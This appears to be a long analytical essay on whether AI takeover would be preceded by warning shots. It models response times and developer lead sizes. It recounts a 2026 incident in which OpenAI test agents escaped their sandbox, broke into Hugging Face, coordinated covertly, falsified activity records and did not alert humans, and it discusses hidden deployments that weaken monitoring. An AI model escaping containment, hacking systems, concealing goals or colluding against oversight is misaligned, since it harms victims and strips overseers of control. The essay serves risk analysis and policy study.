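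A developer who penalises every lie it catches may end up with an AI that tells only lies that go undetected. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that AI companies retrain a model until bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. They contrast this with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable cause of the fatal Apollo 1 fire to particular wires and a leaking coolant line, and changed the spacecraft. If retraining only hides the behaviour, the developer has wasted that warning and is less likely to get another.

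Successful concealment makes K smaller, because the first visible sign comes later. The warning could then come too late even in a gradual takeoff. Suppose an AI shows nothing until six months of progress at the old pace remain. At twice that pace, people would have three months to act, so a response that takes nine months would be six months late.

However, an AI would find it hard to hide bad goals. Every copy would have to behave well in every test and every job from the time its goals first went wrong, when it may not yet be very good at hiding them. The danger is greater if an AI acquires bad goals late in its development, when it is already skilled. Nobody knows whether the bad goals or the skill is more likely to come first.

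### Why people may disagree about what they have seen

People can all see an incident and still not agree that it calls for action. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. The students in groups didn't want to look panicky, so they tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting.

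Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects AI to produce many warning signs, but none that works like an alarm. He thinks experts will always be able to explain a sign away, and people who don't know how to build human-level AI will feel that it is far off until somebody builds it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one.

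Yudkowsky expected the heads of leading AI groups to keep dismissing the danger of extinction until almost the end, but at least one of them does not dismiss it. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as seeing a decent chance that AI will eventually call for much stronger action than it does today, once there is better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Yudkowsky's argument is still right that people can disagree about how much evidence is enough.

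So far, the warning signs have also tended to come in their least worrying form. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AIs have tried to escape in laboratory tests, but only some of the time and in contrived situations, and they may have been playing a role. When a later model tries a little harder, people no longer treat it as news. A real disaster would be harder to ignore, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to come from an AI much weaker than the ones they fear, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI for defence.

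*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) considers several possible disasters as warnings and finds a weakness in each. A pandemic would be sudden and horrifying, but people might never learn that AI helped cause it, since scientists still disagree even about where COVID-19 came from. Investigators could more easily trace a cyberattack to AI, but the victims would probably respond by buying more AI to defend themselves.

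These are cases of people misusing AI, so they may be a poor guide to an AI that acts against its own operators. In that case, the developer might be able to tell directly from its records what the AI had done, and giving AI more work would be a less obvious remedy. The post leaves fully autonomous rogue AI for later research, so its pessimistic conclusion is least well supported for the kind of warning sign that matters most to a takeover.

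### Whether people would act in time

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares uses the response to COVID-19 to predict how governments would respond to a warning sign from AI. He thought a pandemic that killed millions should have made it fairly easy to restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them. Few people do this research and little money depends on it, yet governments came nowhere near a worldwide ban. Soares expects them to do worse on AI because it has enormous economic interests behind it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

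Commenters replied with cases in which governments had acted strongly, sometimes before any harm occurred. They cited the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of computers before the year 2000 and the American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. One commenter who had worked on British policy during the pandemic felt that it had been easy to influence. Another suggested that AI companies might slow down after a warning shot without being legally required to. A defender of Soares answered that he thinks AI is a much harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

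COVID-19 is a mixed precedent. In early 2020 many governments closed schools, borders and businesses within weeks, but governments have done little to prevent the next pandemic. A commenter on Soares's post notes that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for significant legislation, which is far too long for any row of the first table. Ordering a few companies to switch off a model is more like closing a border, and could be just as quick if officials knew which model to switch off and had the power to give the order.

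Karnofsky is right, in his comparison with revolts, that people can go from peace to fighting very quickly. That is a reason to expect little time between the first open conflict and the decisive one, but it doesn't show that the response must be slower than the revolt. Governments also mobilise quickly, and many revolts fail because some of the rebels move too soon. However, a government facing rebels has an army and plans for using it, while *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is working on what to do after a warning shot from AI.

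Preparation shortens R directly. If people decide beforehand which events should trigger a pause, and who can order one, they don't have to start arguing about it during a crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the invasion of Iraq. Some American officials already wanted to topple Iraq's government, and they used the 11 September attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unconnected to them. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes the same point about individuals. Its author reacted strongly to ChatGPT because they had spent years working out what such a system would mean.

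AI could shorten R too. In listing counterarguments to its own case, AI Impacts says that AI will probably speed up both the arrival of new risks and the work of detecting and responding to them. If AI sped up every part of the response as much as it sped up AI progress, the margin would be (K − R)/v. With the numbers used above, the margin would still be a month and a half at ten times the old pace. A speed-up can turn a positive margin negative only if some part of the response speeds up less than AI progress does.

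Part of the response would probably speed up too. If six of the nine months go to meetings, negotiations and court cases that still move at human speed, and three to technical work that AI can do ten times as fast, the response takes 6.3 months, but AI reaches takeover capability in 2.4. People could let AIs make more of the decisions, but an AI would have just given them a reason for distrust. If Hubinger is right that AIs will be much alike, the AI that investigates an incident may share the goals of the one that caused it.

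### Signs that appear inside companies

The people who need to respond may not see the warning sign. A developer uses its strongest models internally before it sells them, so the first serious misbehaviour may well happen where outsiders can't observe it. At Anthropic, for example, some of the acceleration METR found was visible only in unreleased models.

This delay matters more the faster AI improves. If the public sees each model four months late and AI improves at twice the old pace, the public is behind by what used to be eight months of progress. At ten times the old pace, it is behind by what used to be 40 months. If K is 24 months, AI improving at that faster pace could go from the first sign to takeover capability before the public had seen the model that showed the sign. Yudkowsky thought it quite possible that people outside the leading project would notice very little until the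 end, as most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the news of Hiroshima.

A rapid takeoff might also lengthen the delay. When a model can greatly speed up its developer's research, the developer has more reason to keep it for that work and less need to sell it.

Insiders could respond faster than any government, since a company can switch off its own model the same day. But the people who see the sign first would also have the most to lose from admitting it, and they could treat it as a fault and fix it quietly. Employees might speak up, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists whistleblowing by AI researchers as a possible warning shot, but outsiders would need a way to check what a whistleblower told them.

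### What gradual and rapid growth do to each link

| Link | Gradual growth | Rapid growth |
|---|---|---|
| A sign occurs | AIs spend years in many kinds of work, with many chances to fail | AIs spend less time in use, though small steps would still produce weak ones |
| Someone notices | Outsiders use models not far behind the best | The sign may appear inside one company |
| People agree | Researchers have time to repeat and explain it, but the public may get used to it | The change is more shocking, but there is little time to investigate |
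| They act | New laws and treaties are possible, but more businesses depend on AI | Only emergency orders and existing plans are quick enough |
| The action works | People can correct a failed response, but more AIs are in more places | People may get one attempt, perhaps with fewer places to shut down |

Gradual growth is better for most links, but it can make agreement harder. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that sudden, unexpected events change minds, and that people stop noticing a danger that grows a little at a time. For example, in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. This would have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier, but news outlets covered it as a defence industry story.

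Visible disruption to ordinary life seems to matter more than technical significance. The same post compares a 2015 cyberattack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours with the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated but drew little lasting attention outside the security field. The Colonial attack reached only the company's billing systems, but it led to fuel shortages and panic buying, and the White House got involved.

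A slower takeoff may not add a month of protection for every month it lasts. If people take an extra year to become alarmed because each incident is only slightly worse than the last, the response time in the example rises from 9 months to 21. Even if they then act as quickly as before, only 3 of the original 15 spare months remain. Governments could avoid much of this delay by deciding in advance what would count as too dangerous, because that threshold wouldn't shift as people got used to AI.

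The extra time also lets people fail and try again. At the old pace, the 24 months in the example are enough for two nine-month responses in a row. At double the pace, there is time for only one, so it has to work. At ten times the pace, people would have to finish most of the response before they saw the sign.

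## What governments and companies did after the 2026 warning signs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. In the debate about whether AIs would give any warning, the critic had put a 90% probability on acts comparable to crimes, and this was one. It was a nearly ideal warning, because the damage was limited and OpenAI later published a detailed account with dates. Those dates can be used to measure parts of the response time, which the margin formula had set at an invented nine months.

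Governments could have found earlier reasons to act in an assessment that METR published on 19 May, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. As URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarises it, METR analysed 44 incidents of AI misbehaviour and concluded that the agents of February and March could plausibly have started minimal rogue deployments, in which copies of an AI run without their developer's permission. METR (2026) rates such incidents by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its instructions and what it did to avoid getting caught.

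### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

The first signs at OpenAI came that same month. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an agent in training on 8 May could not finish a task without internet access, so it tried to get around the block on access and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and agents that were supposed to work separately were leaving each other messages. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.

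On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue. On 5 July, after another alert, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and closed the security holes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

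So people noticed signs on three occasions, and each time they failed to see what the signs meant. The leaders of the July response did not know about the messages the other team had seen in May. They fixed the security fault in front of them, much as Yudkowsky and Soares say companies train away bad behaviour without finding out what caused it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is discouraging because it happened inside one company, which had all the records and did not need to persuade a parliament or a foreign government.

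### From the break-in to OpenAI's admission

Hugging Face was faster, detecting the intrusion within days and announcing it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company blamed autonomous AI agents but could not identify the model behind them, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Its own AI, running on a Chinese open-weight model, went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. This is some support for the hope that AI will speed up responses to threats as well as the threats themselves.

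OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It learned of its connection to the break-in only after an alarm on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI said those attacks had played no part in the break-in, but staff investigating them found stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's systems, so the connection might have come out anyway, though perhaps later. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

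OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. It began blocking the test on 20 July, reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and stopped training the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down a version it had missed. In principle a company can switch off its own model the same day, but OpenAI took nine days to find every version, even though, as far as anyone knows, the agents were not trying to stay switched on.

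Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI's detailed report and the access for outside investigators were voluntary. No law required OpenAI to publish so much, so a company with more to hide could have said far less. The public would then know about the break-in but not about the signs in May and June.

### What followed

| Date (2026) | Step | Does it bind anyone? | Position in early December |
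|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | It would bind large developers | In committee |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No | A request to the US government |
| Late August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | Yes, to hand over information | Issued |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | No | OpenAI has announced its own changes |
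| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown | No | Anthropic has begun one of three parts |
| 14 September | Trump calls fears about AI a "hoax" | No | He later softened his tone but still opposes robust regulation |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a White House accord | No | Signed, with no penalties |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | No | No federal law has followed |
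| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | It is a task force and sets no rules for companies by itself | Announced |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | No | Signed, with no deadlines |
| 23 November | The UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework | No | He gave countries a year |

Of the actions in the table, only the subpoena had legally bound anyone by December, and it requires OpenAI to provide information, not to change how it tests or trains its models.

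#### The AI Kill Switch Act and other bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most expensive models to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

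The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face incident. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but this incident began inside a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. This gap is serious because developers run their strongest models internally first.

Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. The department would then have 90 days to write the rules. If Congress and the president approved the bill at the last minute, the rules would be due in early April, more than eight months after OpenAI's admission. This is close to the hypothetical nine months, and it is a best case. If AI were improving at ten times the old pace, the 15-day reporting deadline would let a developer make what used to be five months of progress before telling the department anything.

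Other bills are no further along. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing the most advanced models, would stop states from imposing certain new obligations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require audits when AI systems help build new models. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been in committee since May 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

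Doing more has public support. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and say they will act on AI when they take over in January. But as of 4 December there was no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

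#### What the companies offered

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Such preparation would shorten the response to a later warning, even if it did nothing about this one. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

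Amodei, who had signed it, went further on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two main reasons: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) lays out his plan:

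- Leading companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- The US government might exempt AI companies from competition law so that they could agree on safety standards together.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's, so that nobody sped up while others slowed down.

Anthropic committed to the first part, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) says Anthropic has started, with outsiders evaluating its latest model before release. The other two parts need governments. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he was not asking companies to stop training models.

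Two criticisms of the plan bear on whether it could work in time. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank regulators, because bank regulators can call on serious government penalties. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* expresses doubt that anyone could enforce an international speed limit. Satellites could count missiles for the arms-control treaties that Amodei takes as a model, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the companies might be able to tell the difference, so the third part of the plan depends more on the first than it may appear.

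OpenAI slowed down for a while. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its training. In August OpenAI was delaying its next model, Astra, and on 28 September it held back Astra 6.1 because the model had failed to meet its safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). This bears out the commenter on Soares's post who suggested that companies might slow down without a legal requirement. The slowdown did not last, however, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

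#### What governments did

Trump wanted the companies to regulate themselves. On the morning of 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Later that day he and the heads of six companies signed an accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and report to a committee of its board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

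The next day's Senate hearing was about rogue AI agents, and Altman declined an invitation to testify. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that several senators worried China would pull ahead if America slowed down. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents run loose. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

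Later steps were also voluntary or preparatory. The Washington Examiner reported that the director of national intelligence would lead the Super Intelligence Force. The Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The UN appeal, reported by Al Jazeera, gives countries until November 2027, sixteen months after the break-in, to produce a framework.

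### What kind of warning it was

Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR's president told the Senate that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Some had tried to falsify the records of what they were doing. Platformer reports that the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but that no agent did. One of the warnings that the critic of Hubinger's argument had hoped for was an AI exposing another AI in this way.

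Cotra found the incident far more severe than she had expected, and wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected that within six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. Newer models might then join it and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed them more of its work. She did not think a takeover was six months away, but she suspected there might be no other warning this clear, because these agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer and later ones might put the same effort into fooling people.

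"More than halfway" is an impression, and nobody has a scale to check it against. The steps after a hidden deployment also depend on people noticing nothing for months while they give AIs more control. Her worry about concealment has better support. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read thousands of pages of records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not examine the days after 13 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

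OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also uses the term "warning shot", but gives a narrower explanation. The agents were trying to pass a very difficult test with some safeguards switched off, and they kept going when the tasks looked impossible. The company says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. This is reassuring about the products but less so about internal testing, where new models run before those safeguards are in place.

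Others blame the attack on ordinary negligence, a possibility Alberto mentions, and the missed alarms fit that view. If better isolation and a more alert security team would have prevented the attack, people may have more time than Cotra fears, because companies can fix those things now. But poor security doesn't explain why so many of the agents tried to get out. Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing, and Platformer cites a British government study in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time.

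Some people also suspect that the calls for a slowdown and the incident itself are advertising, or an attempt by the leading companies to get rules that would shut out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable about the calls for a slowdown, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. It doesn't fit the incident well, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI has since been subpoenaed and sued. The suspicion may still delay a response, because outsiders least trust the motives of the people who know most about the danger, which gives officials a reason to wait if they want one.

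Governments may also learn about hacking from the incident without learning about loss of control. Much of the legal reaction has treated it as a break-in. The lawsuit relies on California's computer-access law, and Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, argued that companies should pay for the damage their AIs cause. Liability would give developers a reason to be careful, but it applies only after harm has occurred, and there would be nobody to collect from after a successful takeover. The Kill Switch Act and Trahan's proposed audits do address loss of control.

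### How long each step took

| Link | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign to notice | 8 May | About 26 May | About 18 days |
| Notice to understanding, inside OpenAI | About 26 May | 20 July | About 55 days |
| Start of the break-in to Hugging Face's announcement | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days |
| Understanding to OpenAI's admission | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
| Understanding to shutdown of the last known version | 20 July | 29 July | 9 days |
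| Notice to OpenAI's full public account | About 26 May | 26 August | About 3 months |
| Admission to a binding federal law | 21 July | None by 5 December | More than 4½ months |

The slowest step inside OpenAI was working out what the signs meant. A 55-day delay would hardly matter in a four-year takeoff, but it would use up nearly half of a four-month one. OpenAI has promised more monitoring and a more centralised response to incidents, which could shorten this delay considerably. The legislative delay is harder to shorten, and the figure in the last row is a minimum because that delay is still growing.

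AI kept improving in the meantime. If other developers have moved at roughly the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the four and a half months since OpenAI's admission brought about nine months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July and had introduced GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Cotra's six months end in late February, before the earliest date the Kill Switch Act's rules could be due, and Amodei's 6 to 12 months could end as early as March. Both forecasts may be too pessimistic, but if either is about right, the first binding rules would come after the danger they are meant to prevent was already possible.

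A single case can't establish how fast governments would respond to something worse. Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and most people could live as usual without noticing it. Governments that closed borders within weeks in 2020 might move just as fast after an AI attack that cut off electricity or killed people. The response also came under a president who opposed restrictions, a few months before an election that his party lost, so the same incident in 2027 might lead to a law sooner. The figures for noticing, however, may overstate how readily people would notice other incidents, because these agents left plenty of evidence and people eventually discovered what had happened. Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that many other incidents may never become public.

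A few people are preparing for the next incident. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues say will help Congress find out quickly what happened when an AI system malfunctions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst. Either measure could reduce the weeks people spend working out what they have seen, but it would not give anyone the authority to order a shutdown.

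## How far the leading AI developer pulls ahead of its rivals

The balance-of-power objection doesn't depend on governments acting in time, because an AI that tries to take over still has to get past rival AIs. But rivals that are too far behind may fail to stop it even if they try.

### Turning months into a gap

Estimates of who is ahead usually give a lag in months. In a conflict, though, what counts is the capability gap. If a rival is L months behind and the leader's capability doubles every D months, then:

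gap = 2^(L/D)

L/D is the number of times the leader has doubled its capability since it was where the rival is now. For a lag of six months:

| Doubling time (D) | Doublings in six months | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 times |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 times |

The rival is six months behind in every row. Even if it kept that lag constant throughout a takeoff, it could face a stronger and stronger opponent because AI was improving faster. The blogger thezvi made this point in *On Kimi K3*, about an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. He wrote that "the months are denser now", although Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier models.

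Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that exponential growth preserves the existing ratios of power because the doubling time stays the same. Faster growth, he said, lets a small lead widen. He thought a sudden leap would be worst, because whoever made it could find all the other improvements before anyone else.

When the doubling time is changing, the leader's advantage over a rival L months behind depends on how many doublings the leader has made in the last L months. If the first doubling takes a month and r, the returns to research, is 1.2, ten doublings take about six months. The leader's software would then be about a thousand times as efficient as that of a rival six months behind. If r is 0.7 instead, the leader's software would be about 13 times as efficient as the rival's after six months, but only about 3 times as efficient by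 the end of the year, because the leader would be slowing down while the rival went through its own fastest period of growth. The leader would have a large advantage for only a few months, which would protect people if a takeover needed longer but would also give an AI that wanted to attempt one a reason to hurry.

Real figures give a much smaller gap for now. Mozilla compared closed and open-weight models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, open models were about 4.4 months behind in September 2026, and the length of task that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7, times as long as open models can. Where the best closed models managed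 tasks of 8 to 12 hours, open ones would manage about 5 to 7. If closed models started doubling every month and the lag stayed the same, they would handle tasks about 21 times as long.

Open models were improving faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But open developers learn partly from closed models, so they might slow down as they caught up.

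### Lags in late 2026

The two leading developers are very close. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on its Capabilities Index, although Fable did clearly better on tasks from Epoch's own work, which Epoch graded by hand.

Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of the gap from the same index and from tests of hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests hacking. The researcher Sebastian Raschka looked up how long before each open model's release a closed model had scored as high. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary, gives his results.

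| How far open-weight models trail closed ones | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |
| Score on the day of release | Mostly 2 to 6 months | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch AI's general estimate was about three months in October 2025, so the overall lag may have grown slightly. The lag in hacking has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured earlier. Epoch AI compares the four-month lag, measured in index points, to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI improved twice as fast, a four-month lag would equal about twice that difference.

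Release-day figures make open models look closer than they usually are. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. It was still the best open model on 3 December, but it was then 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open model is released. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

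Chinese developers make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese lag is similar to the open-weight lag. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* gives the average lag since 2023. In May 2026, Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts his estimate with the release, ten weeks later, of Kimi K3, which rivalled the best public American models on key benchmarks. K3's release doesn't show that Amodei was wrong, because Epoch's October estimate for hacking still falls within his range. K3 also beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which its own developer, Moonshot, published results, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

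All these comparisons use public models. Nobody publishes how far ahead the models inside the companies are, but METR's study of Anthropic found that unreleased models were stronger. If a developer keeps its best model in-house for three months, an open model that is four months behind the public ones is seven months behind the developer's best. With capability doubling every three months, that makes the developer's best model about five times as capable as the open one, rather than two and a half times. Companies can also run their own models on far more chips than their customers can. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, gives a rough figure of 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users have.

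### How large a lead would be decisive

Nobody knows how large a lead would give a developer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to overpower all its rivals combined. The formula can't settle this because it leaves out chips, money and armed forces, and more capable AI doesn't give its owner proportionally more soldiers.

Having more chips multiplies a leader's software advantage. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A leader with software four times as efficient as a rival's and ten times the chips could get roughly forty times as much work out of its AIs. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi expects that if AI can do most jobs, the amount of AI a country can run will matter to its economy about as much as labour does today.

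An AI developer could be far ahead of the American government in software and still lose a fight with it, because the government has armed forces. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that the company wouldn't have to fight. It could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery, and he usually imagines that the company's own AIs would have taken it over first.

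### Whether a gradual takeoff keeps rivals close

In 2014, the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one to produce many powerful AIs controlled by many different groups. Companies that built human-level AI commercially would probably license copies to others, and competitors would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure this would be good overall, but they thought it would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one in the short term and make the world less dependent on how any single AI behaved.

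Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a modest lead could be enough for such an advantage even in a soft takeoff. He assumed a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that at several points in the industrial era, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been a heavy favourite against every country of 1910 combined. At the faster speed, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead in that era. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, and he put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

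The comparison is loose, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. Germany in 1939 had better tanks, aircraft and factories than any country had in 1910. A developer four months ahead would have better software but much the same physical equipment as everyone else, unless its AIs could build new weapons in that time.

He also argued that one project could stay ahead of all its competitors without making more discoveries than they do combined, because every project can use what others publish, and the leader can also use what it has kept secret. Spies and leaks would reduce the lead, but perhaps not fast enough. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build its own bomb.

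Kokotajlo later explained a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rivals gain ten new ideas a month, which puts them three months behind. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, the same 30 ideas give the leader a lead of only nine days. It would need 300 ideas to stay three months ahead.

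Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The gap formula describes this situation. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind pushing both cars, which represents progress that everyone shares, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks a lot. Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive lead becomes less likely the more widely takeoff is spread among developers, which is nearly the opposite of what he had first argued. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a decisive lead.

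A faster pace can either widen the capability gap between the leader and its rivals or shorten the time they take to catch up, depending on whether the leader shares what makes it faster. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. Rivals can get some of the same speedup by buying access to Claude or using similar models of their own, but only Anthropic benefits from its unreleased models.

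### What rivals can copy, and how quickly

One way developers with fewer chips can copy a leader is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation doesn't always need much data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text), and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. Epoch estimates that distillation might let a developer match a given level of ability with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but not remove it.

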